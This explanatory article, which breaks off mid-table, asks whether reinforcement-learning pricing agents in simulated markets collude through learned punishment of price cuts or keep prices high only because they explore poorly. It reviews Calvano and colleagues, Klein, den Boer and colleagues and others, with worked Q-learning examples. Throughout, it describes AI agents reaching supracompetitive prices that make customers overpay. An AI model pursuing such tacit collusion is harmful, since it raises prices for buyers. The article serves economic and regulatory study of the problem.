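# Telling strategic misbehavior from learning pathology in reinforcement learning agents

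## What is the dispute about, and how does the standard test market work?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds learns to favor the actions that earned more. When several agents learn at the same time, each is part of the environment that the others are learning about, and the group can settle on an outcome that earns the agents high rewards at other people's expense. The example economists know best is a simulated market in which two sellers let learning agents set their prices. Nobody tells the agents to cooperate, but both end up charging well above the competitive price.

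There are two possible explanations for the high prices. Each agent may have learned that its rival responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, so that undercutting raises profit for one round but lowers it for several rounds afterward. Alternatively, neither agent may have discovered that undercutting is profitable, because they tried it too rarely or only while the rival was still pricing erratically. The prices look the same in both cases. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, posed the question in similar terms and concluded that their agents had learned to punish price cuts.

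The question is still open six years later. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) objected that strategies without any collusive structure can produce the same price pattern. *Management Science* published their revised article in June 2026. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026), they conclude that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except for software that carries out a cartel agreement or was coded to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the 2020 market and reproduced the pattern that looks like punishment, but they argue that no punishment mechanism produces it.

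### What counts as collusion

A supracompetitive price is a price above the one that self-interested sellers would set in a single round of competition. Economists do not treat such a price as proof of collusion. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. By this definition, firms that persuade a government to set a price floor are not colluding, even though customers overpay, because regulation keeps the price high and no firm needs to threaten another.

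The rules Harrington has in mind are reward-punishment schemes. A firm following one keeps to a profitable path while the others do, and responds to departures in a way that makes them unprofitable. In his simplest example, a firm charges the high price as long as everyone has done so, and charges the competitive price forever after anyone undercuts. A short spell of very low prices followed by a return to the high price would also qualify. Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract that no court enforces, so the penalty must both cost the undercutter more than the undercutting earned and be credible. A penalty is credible if, once someone has undercut, the other firms do better by carrying it out than by not doing so.

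In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) named the two explanations. Collusion is genuine when a reward-punishment scheme sustains high prices, and spurious when high prices persist because the agents have not found the profitable price cut. Spurious collusion is not collusion by Harrington's definition, but the name is still used.

### Why the difference matters

Customers overpay by the same amount whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what happens when the market changes. Suppose one seller replaces its agent with a better optimizer. If the old agents were overlooking a profitable price cut, the new agent will find it and lower its price. If the other seller's agent retaliates effectively, the new agent will find that undercutting loses money, and the high price can persist.

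Calvano and colleagues concluded from this in 2020 that firms would quickly dismiss algorithms that grossly fail to optimize, so such algorithms could hardly become an antitrust concern. That seems hasty, because a firm has to notice a missed opportunity before it can act on it, and an owner whose agent earns well above the competitive profit has little reason to look for one.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the scheme is real, a regulator would want to remove the means of retaliation, for instance by limiting how pricing software may react to a rival's past prices. If the cause is a learning failure, those limits could miss it, and changing how the agents explore might do more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that an authority can monitor an outcome but can deter only an agent that carries a rule.

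The dispute also matters for assigning blame. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), US law has worked for over a century by banning backroom deals, but learning algorithms can drive up prices without making one. A reward-punishment scheme at least resembles the arrangement a cartel would make. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that if the agents have no such scheme, the case for treating them like parties to an agreement is weaker. It is a separate question whether even a real scheme would show intent.

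### How Q-learning works

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action from experience. The agent keeps these estimates in a table with a row for each state, meaning what the agent can observe before it acts, and a column for each action. In a pricing problem, the state is usually last round's prices and the action is the next price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and then choosing the action that looks best in every later round. The discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on profit one round later, so at δ = 0.95 a dollar next round counts as 95 cents and a dollar in two rounds as about 90 cents.

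The agent starts from rough guesses and corrects them as it goes. Suppose it takes action a in state s, earns profit π, and lands in a new state s′. It then replaces the old entry by a weighted average:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′]

The term in brackets is a new sample of the action's value. It adds the profit just earned to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, according to the current table. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the sample moves the old estimate.

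A numerical example shows where the trouble can start. Suppose an agent can price high or low, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the values in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analyzed most closely in 2020. Both sellers priced high last round. In that row of the table, pricing high has a value of 6.00 and pricing low has 5.90, so the agent would normally price high. This time it tries the low price while the rival stays high, and it earns 0.3679 instead of the 0.3375 it would have earned by pricing high. The new state is "own price low, rival's price high", and the best entry in that row is 5.40. The sample is 0.3679 + 0.95 × 5.40 = 5.498, so the entry for pricing low falls from 5.90 to 0.85 × 5.90 + 0.15 × 5.498 = 5.84.

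The undercut earned more that round, but the estimate for undercutting fell because the entry was only 5.40. Had it been 6.00, the same undercut would have raised the estimate to 5.93. The entry may be low because the rival really does retaliate from that state, or because the agent visited that state only a handful of times, early on, when the rival was still pricing at random, and has rarely returned. Much of the dispute is about what produces entries like this one.

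An agent that always took the highest entry would never correct its estimates for actions that look bad, so it also needs to explore by trying actions it does not currently rate best. Usually, the agent picks a price at random with probability ε and takes the highest entry otherwise. ε declines over time as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds. At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value in that same 2020 experiment, the probability of a random price starts at 100 percent and falls to 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million, by which point the agent rarely tests anything new.

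The amount of exploration needed depends on α. With α = 0.25, the starting guess still accounts for more than 30 percent of an entry's value after four updates, while with α = 0.15 and twenty updates its share is under 4 percent. In the 2020 experiments, the starting guess is the discounted profit that a price would bring if the rival chose at random forever. That assumption about the rival is roughly true at the outset and quite wrong later.

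Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, under certain conditions, chiefly that the agent keeps trying every action. This guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at the same time, because each agent's rivals keep changing and an action's payoff today may be a poor guide to its payoff next month. The agents may never settle on stable policies, or may settle on poor ones, so researchers have to check afterwards. In a 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues ended each run once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds, and they ran each experiment 1,000 times. With learning and exploration then switched off, each agent has a frozen policy, which is a list that gives one price for every state.

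The formula above uses single-action updating, which means that each round it corrects only the entry for the action just taken. An agent that knows how demand works and sees the rival's price can instead use counterfactual updating, which also corrects the entries for actions it didn't take. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, give the example of a firm that charges $7 while its rival charges $8. The firm's agent learns only from the profit at $7 if it uses single-action updating, but with counterfactual updating it also works out what it would have earned at $6, or at any other price, and corrects all of those estimates at once.

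Papers on this subject use "synchronous" and "asynchronous" in different senses. Asker and colleagues call single-action updating "asynchronous" and counterfactual updating "synchronous", as do Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, use the words for timing, so firms are synchronous when they change prices at the same moment. They note the conflict, and add that another group of researchers uses "synchrony" for how often the agents choose matching actions. It is safer to avoid these words and to describe updating as single-action or counterfactual, and price changes as simultaneous or separate.

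### The standard market

The market that Calvano and colleagues built in 2020 has become the common test bed. It has two sellers with similar but not identical products. In each round both set a price at the same time, and buyers divide themselves between seller 1, seller 2 and buying nothing. The division follows a logit formula, a standard tool in empirical economics, in which shares shift smoothly as prices change:

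share of seller 1 = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 stands for buying nothing. The 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to buyers, and a smaller number would make buyers switch more readily. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a seller's profit is its price minus 1, times its share. Demand has no random shocks.

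If each seller picks its best price against the other's in a single round, both charge about 1.47. Each then serves 47 percent of buyers and earns 0.2229. This competitive price is above cost because the products are not perfect substitutes. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93, sell each product to 36 percent of buyers, and earn 0.3375 on each, which is 51 percent more than each competing seller earns.

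Q-learning needs a finite list of actions, so the agents choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The exact competitive and monopoly prices both fall between prices on this list. Each agent remembers one round and sees both of that round's prices exactly. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 actions in each, 3,375 Q-table entries to estimate. The discount factor is 0.95.

Two scales report how high the agents end up. The profit gain measures profit:

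Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The price index, CI, does the same with prices. On both scales, 0 is one-round competition and 1 is full monopoly, but the values in between differ. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) calculate in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that at a price halfway between competition and monopoly, the price index is 0.5 and the profit gain is 0.70. The profit gain is higher because profit levels off as the price nears the monopoly level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use the name "collusion index" for the price scale, whereas Eschenbaum and Meylahn, like Conjeaud and colleagues, use it for the profit scale. Readers therefore need to know which scale a "collusion index" uses before comparing scores.

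Neither scale measures collusion. Den Boer and colleagues point out that two sellers who charge the monopoly price no matter what happens reach a profit gain of 1, even though their strategies include no punishment and either would lose heavily to a rival that undercut it. By their calculation, two sellers that pick at random from the 15 prices charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.2799, which is about 0.5 on both scales. Random pricing scores this high because most of the permitted prices lie above the competitive one. A small positive score can also result from the spacing of the price grid. If both sellers settle on the step just above the competitive price, the profit gain is about 0.12.

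The score can also err in the other direction, by missing punishment schemes that could hold up a higher price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn examined a version with three prices, for which researchers have computed every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which each earns the most possible against the other. Of the 28 equilibria with a profit gain of 0, 27 contain such a scheme. The punishment is permanent, so from most starting points the market ends up at the low price and stays there, and the score reflects only that price.

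### Two prices instead of fifteen

With 15 prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, and nobody can go through them. Den Boer and colleagues therefore cut the market down to two prices, the competitive one (low) and the monopoly one (high). The profits in a single round are:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| **Seller prices low** | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

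This is a prisoner's dilemma. Pricing low earns a seller more whatever the rival does, yet both earn more when both price high. With one round of memory there are four states, and a strategy has to name a price for each, which gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs. A computer can check them all. Three strategies matter most:

| Last round (own price, rival's price) | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
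|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | low | high | high |
| high, low | low | low | low |
| low, high | low | low | low |
| low, low | low | low | high |

Always defect is the competitive strategy. Grim trigger is a small version of Harrington's simple example. If either of two grim-trigger sellers sets a low price once, both price low forever. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last price after a good payoff (0.3375 or 0.3679) and switches after a poor one. Den Boer and colleagues count both grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift as having a reward-punishment scheme, but note that collusion under grim trigger ends permanently after a single slip, even a random one during exploration. Of these strategies, only win-stay lose-shift lets collusion survive a slip.

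Retaliation can make undercutting unprofitable in this market. Suppose two win-stay lose-shift sellers price high and one undercuts the other once. The undercutting seller earns 0.3679 that round, which is 0.0304 more than usual. In the next round both price low and it earns 0.2229, which is 0.1146 less than usual, or 0.1089 less after discounting at δ = 0.95. Both then return to the high price, so the seller has lost more than three times what it gained. Against grim trigger, the low prices never end, and the discounted loss comes to about 2.18.

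A pair of sellers that prices high in all four states would charge the same price as the win-stay lose-shift pair, earn the same profit and score the same 1 on both scales. But either seller could earn 9 percent more in every round by pricing low, because the other would keep pricing high. The two pairs differ only in how they would respond to a price cut, which is set in rows of the table that ordinary play never reaches.

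## Why did the first experiments look like punishment?

The earliest experiments with Q-learning sellers recorded only where the market settled, so they could not show how the agents would respond to a price cut. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, Waltman and Kaymak (2006) found that Q-learning agents can end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They warned that this behavior may not be an equilibrium, meaning that one of the agents might earn more with a different policy.

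Two years later, *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) studied firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In this setting, called Cournot competition, the price falls as total output rises. The firms generally held output down, which kept the price up, though usually not as high as a monopolist would keep it. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion and presented Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain collusion without a punishment mechanism.

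Harrington's definition of collusion excludes high prices without punishment. Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the firms in that study restricted output even more when they had no memory and cared only about current profit. Such firms cannot respond to what a rival did last round and have no reason to fear a response. Calvano and colleagues suspected that the firms had failed to learn the best strategy. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, also thought the result might be spurious.

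### High prices across ten thousand settings

Calvano and colleagues first checked that high prices did not depend on particular learning settings. They tried 100 values of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, with each of 100 values of β, which sets how fast exploration fades. When exploration fades fastest, an agent visits each Q-table entry only about 4 times through random exploration alone, which they considered barely enough for decent learning. When it fades slowest, the agent makes about 450 such visits. With 1,000 sessions for each combination, the full grid comes to ten million.

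Nearly all the sessions met the 100,000-round stopping rule. They took about 400,000 rounds when the agents explored little and several million when they explored a lot. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent everywhere on the grid, compared with about 50 percent for sellers that price at random.

It tended to be highest where exploration was extensive and α was low, although pushing either setting too far reduced it again. This is some evidence against the view that the agents had overlooked a profitable price cut, because agents that try more prices should be more likely to find it. It is not conclusive, because both agents explore at once, and each one's extra exploration makes what its rival learns less reliable.

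They looked more closely at α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, where the average profit gain was 85 percent. In 28 percent of sessions, both agents settled on the same constant price, and in 37 percent they settled on constant but different prices. The remaining sessions ended in price cycles, most of which repeated every two rounds.

### Forcing a price cut

To find out why neither agent undercut, Calvano and colleagues made one of them do it. Their forced-deviation test starts with two frozen policies and the prices the session settled on. In round 1, the experimenters override one agent and set the price that would earn it the most in that round. The rival sees only the previous round's prices, so it still charges its usual high price. From round 2 on, both agents follow their own policies again, and the experimenters record their prices. They ran the test on all 1,000 sessions. When a session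 had ended in a cycle, they repeated the test from every point of the cycle and averaged the results.

The rival cut its price in round 2. Prices then gradually recovered, and in most cases the low-price phase ended after 5 to 7 rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the deviating agent earned less in total, after discounting, than if it had left its price alone. A forced deviation lasting five rounds produced a similar pattern.

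The most common shared price was 1.78, which accounts for almost 20 percent of the sessions where both agents charged the same constant price. Calvano and colleagues forced cuts of different sizes from there. However deep the cut, the rival lowered its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The deviating agent's results were as follows:

| Forced price in round 1 | Deviator's own choice in round 2 (approximate) | Change in its discounted profit | Share of cases in which the cut did not pay |
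|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.56 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
| 1.66 | 1.58 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |

The market's profit formula shows why a price cut loses money overall. When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns about 0.322 per round. A seller that cuts to 1.58 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns 0.353, a gain of 0.031. In round 2, with both prices near 1.55, the seller that cut earns about 0.25, which is 0.07 below its usual profit. That loss is about twice the gain from the cut, and profit stays below normal for several more rounds.

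A 3 percent loss is larger than it sounds because it is a share of all future profit. At δ = 0.95, a steady stream of profit is worth 20 times one round's profit, so the loss equals 60 percent of one round's profit, or about 0.19. This is roughly six times what the price cut earned.

The deviating agent also cut its own price much further in round 2, from 1.74 to 1.55. It would have had no reason to do this if its rival were going to charge 1.78 again, as it had the round before. The deeper cut makes more sense if the rival was about to cut its price too. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the deviating agent had learned to anticipate the punishment.

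Calvano and colleagues never saw their agents learn grim trigger, which breaks down when exploration produces random low prices. They found the agents' behavior closer to the "stick-and-carrot" strategies that the economist Dilip Abreu described in 1986, in which a short, harsh punishment precedes a return to cooperation. The agents' punishment was milder, since prices stayed well above the competitive price of 1.47, and their return to cooperation was gradual instead of immediate.

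In 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to their high long-run level from every one of the 225 possible price pairs. Once the two sellers' policies are frozen, they determine which price pair follows each one. A pair or cycle where prices settle is called an attractor, and the starting pairs that lead to it are its basin. In the session that Calvano and colleagues drew in full, the return took 6 steps on average and 18 at most. Prices first moved toward the low end of the range and then climbed, even when both sellers had departed from the usual price.

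### Why they inferred genuine collusion

When Calvano and colleagues forced an agent to cut its price, the cut usually lost money, which they took as evidence that the agent had not been missing a profitable opportunity. The agents also priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or gave no weight to the future, unlike the firms in Waltman and Kaymak's study. In about half the sessions at the chosen settings, each agent's play was a best response to the other's policy. After small forced cuts, both prices fell below the forced price before recovering. The team thought a mechanical drift back to a resting point would not easily explain this.

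Across the grid, they also found a correlation of 0.76 between the profit gain and the harshness of the punishment, measured as the percentage by which the rival cut its price in round 2. They called this another sign of genuine tacit collusion, meaning collusion without communication.

The correlation between harsher punishment and higher profit gains is weaker evidence than it looks. The rival's price fell to roughly 1.55 whether the sellers had started from 1.70 or from 1.93, a cut of about 10 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second. Pairs with higher prices would therefore score as harsher punishers even if every pair fell back to the same level. Higher prices also bring higher profit gains, so some of the correlation may come from this arithmetic rather than from harsher punishment holding prices up.

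Adding sellers was a harder test, because collusion usually becomes more difficult as their number grows. The profit gain fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Punishments remained, and tended to be longer and harsher than with two sellers.

More sellers also make learning harder, because each agent's Q-table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When the team compensated by giving three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 percent and more sessions ended in equilibrium. If poor learning were the main cause of the high profits, better learning should have reduced them.

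Several other changes also left profits high. Random swings in demand lowered the profit gain to between 70 and 80 percent, depending on their size, and giving the sellers 100 prices to choose from instead of 15 lowered it to 70 percent. When the team made one seller's cost a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 71 percent.

The evidence for the punishment explanation was weaker when one seller entered and left the market at random. The profit gain dropped below 60 percent but remained far above the competitive level. Punishments were rather mild, a sizable fraction of price cuts paid off, and fewer than 10 percent of sessions ended in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues attributed these results to the larger Q-table and the added uncertainty. In this version, at least, effective deterrence cannot account for all of the extra profit, since many price cuts were profitable.

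### Sellers that take turns

Klein ran a similar experiment in which the sellers take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two rounds. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. In the main version, each seller chooses among seven evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1 and sees only its rival's current price. The sellers' joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5.

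This gives each agent a Q-table of 49 entries. Under Klein's exploration schedule for sessions of 500,000 rounds, an agent makes about five times as many random moves per entry as in the 2020 experiment. Too little exploration is therefore less likely to explain the high prices, although each agent is still learning while its rivals change.

Of 1,000 sessions, 667 ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, both agents charged the price that maximizes joint profit. Klein forced a deviation in those 241 sessions and found that it set off a downward price spiral before prices returned to their old level, and that the deviating agent lost money overall. The loss was expected, since neither agent can gain by deviating from an equilibrium, but the test shows how it comes about.

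In each of the 241 sessions, prices fall for several rounds and then jump straight back to the joint-profit price. Because the jumps happen at different times, averaging over the sessions makes the recovery look gradual. Calvano and colleagues had checked for this problem in their own experiment by plotting the spread of responses across sessions, and reported that their pattern was not an artifact of averaging.

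When Klein's agents had 25 prices to choose from instead of seven, almost no sessions ended in equilibrium, yet average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. Most sessions settled into cycles in which the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price. Within a session, the same agent always made the jump. It bore the cost of resetting the price, while its rival earned about as much as under full collusion, or even more. The rival was typically playing a best response, but the agent that reset the price was not. The high profits therefore rested partly on one agent's mistake, whereas with seven prices the same learning method had produced equilibria with punishment.

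### Sellers that cannot see each other's choices

In both of these experiments, an agent can see exactly what its rival charged. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) removes that information. Two sellers choose how much to produce, and the market price equals a demand level minus their total output. The demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each agent sees only last round's price, so a low price may mean that the rival produced more or that demand was weak.

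The agents still reached a profit gain of 76 percent, compared with 84 percent when they could see each other's output and demand was steady. Hiding the outputs also shrinks the Q-table from 3,375 entries to 555, which confounds the comparison. With steady demand, the smaller table raised the profit gain to 90 percent. After accounting for table size and random demand, Calzolari and colleagues estimated that imperfect monitoring itself lowered the profit gain by about 9 percentage points. With larger demand shocks, the estimate rose to about 17 points.

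When the team forced one agent to raise its output, the other produced more in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier levels. The agents' memory covers only one round, so they cannot track how long a punishment has lasted. On average, though, they produced more after a low price than after a high one. The extra output was small enough for the price to rise again, which led to a milder response in the next round.

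Suppose, for example, that demand is fixed, so that the price is always 300 minus total output. Each seller produces 80 units if the last price was 140, plus 0.4 units for every unit by which it fell short of 140. If one seller expands to 100 units, the price drops to 120. Both then produce 88 units, and the price rises to 124. In the next round they produce 86.4 units each, the price rises to 127.2, and it continues to climb toward 140. The sellers can produce this gradual return by responding only to the last price, without keeping track of how many rounds have passed since the expansion.

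The agents also increased output after a round of weak demand, even when neither had deviated. That fits the economic theory of collusion under imperfect monitoring, since without this response a seller could expand its output and let its rival blame the low price on weak demand.

This study reports how output responded to a forced deviation but, unlike the 2020 study, does not report what the deviation cost. In the made-up example, expanding to 100 units earns the seller 800 extra in the first round and loses it about 940 afterward, so the expansion is unprofitable. If the sellers responded with 0.3 units instead of 0.4, the later loss would be only about 370 and the expansion would be profitable. Output would still show a price war followed by a gradual recovery.

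## Can poor exploration alone keep prices high?

Agents without memory cannot punish a price cut, so if their prices stay high, the cause must be how they learn. Calvano and colleagues tested such agents in 2023 and found that the outcome depended on how the agents explored.

The two sellers offer identical products that cost 1 to make. Buyers go to the cheaper seller and pay at most 2, so 2 is the monopoly price. The agents choose among 15 prices, from slightly below cost to slightly above 2. Competition should bring the price down to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, because at much higher prices a seller can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other.

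When the agents explored at random, as in the 2020 experiments, prices almost always fell to 1.07 and never ended more than one step above it. In the other version, the agents explored only because their starting estimates were set too high, a technique called optimistic initialization, and they settled on prices well above cost. Asker and colleagues had earlier found high prices with the same technique. When the 2023 team combined the two methods, prices came closer to cost the more the agents relied on random exploration. The team averaged each of its results over 1,000 runs.

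### How optimistic estimates end the search too early

Under optimistic initialization, an agent's starting estimates are higher than what any price can earn. The agent always charges the price with the highest estimate. When that price earns less than estimated, its estimate falls until another price has the highest one, and the agent switches to that price. The agent therefore tries the prices in turn. It stops searching once the estimate for one price has settled at what that price earns and all the other estimates are lower.

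For example, suppose two sellers can charge 1.50 or 1.90, the unit cost is 1, and total sales are one unit per round. If both charge 1.90, they split the sales and earn 0.45 each. If both charge 1.50, they earn 0.25 each. A seller that charges 1.50 against 1.90 earns 0.50 and its rival earns nothing. The agents care only about current profit, and each new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the latest profit (a learning rate of 0.5). With the starting estimates in the top row, the two agents learn as follows:

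| Round | Price both charge | A's estimate for 1.50 | A's estimate for 1.90 | B's estimate for 1.50 | B's estimate for 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.950 | 0.550 | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.625 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.425 | 0.550 | 0.438 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 0.425 | 0.475 | 0.438 | 0.475 |

The estimates for 1.90 keep falling toward 0.45 but never drop below the estimates for 1.50, so neither seller charges 1.50 again. Either could now earn 0.50 by charging 1.50, but neither learns this because each tried that price only in rounds when the other did too.

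A single random price cut would break the pattern. Suppose seller A randomly charges 1.50 after the estimates for 1.90 have settled at 0.45. It earns 0.50, and its estimate for 1.50 rises to 0.4625, which is now its highest. Seller B sells nothing, and its estimate for 1.90 halves to 0.225. From the third round after the cut onward, both sellers charge 1.50.

Optimistic starting estimates do not always lead to high prices. If A's estimates start at 0.90 for the low price and 0.80 for the high one, and B's start at 1.00 and 0.70, both sellers end up at 1.50. The outcome depends heavily on which prices the agents happen to try in the same round. Optimistic initialization also concentrates the search in the early rounds, when the rival is still searching. Calvano and colleagues note that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, warn against using optimistic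 initialization in environments that change.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that optimistic initialization seems to explain why agents that have no memory, or give no weight to future profits, sometimes reach high prices. That explanation looks too narrow, because their experiment compared plenty of random exploration with none and did not test a small amount. The agents that explored randomly each made about 2,500 random choices over a run, or roughly 170 for each of the 15 prices.

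Calvano and colleagues suspected that a different exploration problem caused the high prices that Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008. Waltman and Kaymak's agents used softmax exploration, which picks prices with higher estimated values more often. A parameter called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature the agent picks almost at random, and as the temperature approaches zero it nearly always picks the price with the highest estimated value. Calvano and colleagues thought the temperature had probably been lowered too fast for the agents to learn.

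### Prices that lock in when exploration ends

In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved that high prices can persist without optimistic estimates. The proof covers any number of sellers and any finite list of prices. It assumes that demand and costs stay the same over time and that each seller remembers the last round's prices. The sellers explore by softmax until a deadline, then always charge the price with the highest estimate. The one-round game must have a competitive price and another price, here called the high price, at which every seller earns more. The learning rate can be any constant between 0 and 1, or it can vary within that range as long as it doesn't fade so fast that learning effectively stops.

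Under these assumptions, all sellers charge the high price forever after the deadline if every seller's Q-table meets two conditions at that moment:

- The high price has the highest entry in the row for the last prices before the deadline, and also in the row for "everyone charged the high price".
- In the row for "everyone charged the high price", no other entry is greater than π/(1 − δ), where π is a seller's profit per round when all charge the high price.

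Once every seller charges the high price, each corrects only its entry for charging that price again. That entry moves toward π/(1 − δ), the value of earning π forever. The second condition ensures that no other entry ends up above it. Both conditions can hold even if undercutting would be profitable in the actual market, because the agent's estimate for undercutting may be wrong and the agent never corrects it after the deadline.

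Chica and colleagues then asked whether learning can produce such a table when every entry starts at zero. This is the opposite of optimism, because any price that has earned a profit now looks better than one the agent has not tried. Suppose every seller happens to draw the high price in every round before the deadline. None of them has then tried to undercut the others, so the entry for undercutting is still zero and both conditions hold. The probability of locking in the high price is therefore at least

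the product, over all sellers and all rounds t before the deadline, of 1 / (1 + m × e^(−yₜ/τₜ))

Here m + 1 is the number of prices and τₜ is the temperature. The learned estimate for the high price is at least yₜ by round t, and yₜ equals 0 in the first two rounds. More profitable high prices and faster learning raise the bound, while higher temperatures lower it.

With two sellers, two prices and two rounds of exploration, the lower bound on the probability is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. With 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,625, however long exploration lasts. The true probability may be much higher, because the calculation counts only one path to the high price. The theorem shows that lock-in can happen, but it is little help in estimating how often.

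The argument also gives no general reason to expect high prices rather than low ones, because where the sellers end up depends on which prices they happen to try. Chica and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to the competitive price, provided that it earns a profit. In the example with two prices and two rounds, the bound for locking in the low price is also 1 in 16.

A second result assumes random initial Q-tables, some of which favor the high price from the start. It requires the learning rates across all exploration rounds to sum to less than 1/4. At the 2020 experiment's rate of 0.15, two exploration rounds exceed this limit, so the result applies to agents that learn very little before the deadline.

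The same lock-in occurs under the same two conditions if random exploration has no deadline but fades quickly enough that it eventually stops. The starting estimates in the 2020 market would have met the second condition. The highest was about 6.3, for charging 1.58 against a rival that prices at random. A seller that charges 1.78 forever, with its rival doing the same, earns a discounted total of about 6.4. An agent that never tested a cut from 1.78 would therefore have kept rating the cut as the worse choice.

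However, the 2020 agents did test such price cuts. At the settings Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, random exploration reached each entry about 20 times, enough to erase almost all of the starting estimate. Any mistake about undercutting would therefore have to come from tests made while the rival was behaving differently.

Real punishment can also satisfy the two conditions, because it keeps the entry for undercutting low. Chica and colleagues show that grim trigger can sustain the locked-in price, and so can a strategy that charges the high price in every state and therefore never punishes.

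Poor exploration can also limit competition when agents do not set prices. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied agents that buy and sell a storable good, and applied this to batteries on an electricity market. Battery operators profit from the difference between low and high electricity prices. That difference narrows as more batteries trade, so the operators earn more as a group if each trades less. The agents observed only past market prices and their own payoffs, yet quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attributed this to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

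They found that a regulator may be able to correct the market by requiring decentralized learning or by intervening while the agents learn. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) reported that exploring more thoroughly made such agents compete more.

### Too much exploration prevents punishment

More exploration does not always lower prices, because agents with memory also need to explore to discover punishment strategies. These strategies are profitable only once the rival's behavior has become fairly predictable. Den Boer and colleagues worked out how predictable it must be in their two-price market. They assumed that the rival follows its strategy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the two prices at random, then calculated which strategies are best responses to themselves.

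If the rival always prices at random (ε = 1), its next price does not depend on what a seller does now. The rival therefore cannot punish the seller or reward cooperation, so the seller should charge whatever earns the most against a random price. Den Boer and colleagues proved that, for any discount factor, this is the only equilibrium when ε is close enough to 1. In the two-price market, this means always charging the low price.

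Win-stay lose-shift becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.95 only when ε falls below about 0.292. To see why, suppose both sellers have been pricing high and one considers a single price cut. Its expected gain in the current round is

(1 − ε/2) × 0.0304 + (ε/2) × 0.1049

The rival usually prices high, and the cut then earns 0.0304 extra. But with probability ε/2 the rival picks the low price at random. Pricing low then earns 0.1049 more than pricing high, so the cut also protects the seller against the rival's random low prices. The expected loss in the next round is

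0.95 × (1 − ε) × [(1 − ε/2) × 0.1146 − (ε/2) × 0.2499]

This loss shrinks as ε grows, for two reasons. The rival's random low prices can start a punishment even when the seller has not undercut, so undercutting makes less difference to whether one occurs. A punishment round also costs less, because the rival may price high by chance, while in a normal round it may price low by chance. The two amounts compare as follows:

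| Exploration rate ε | Expected gain from the cut | Expected loss afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
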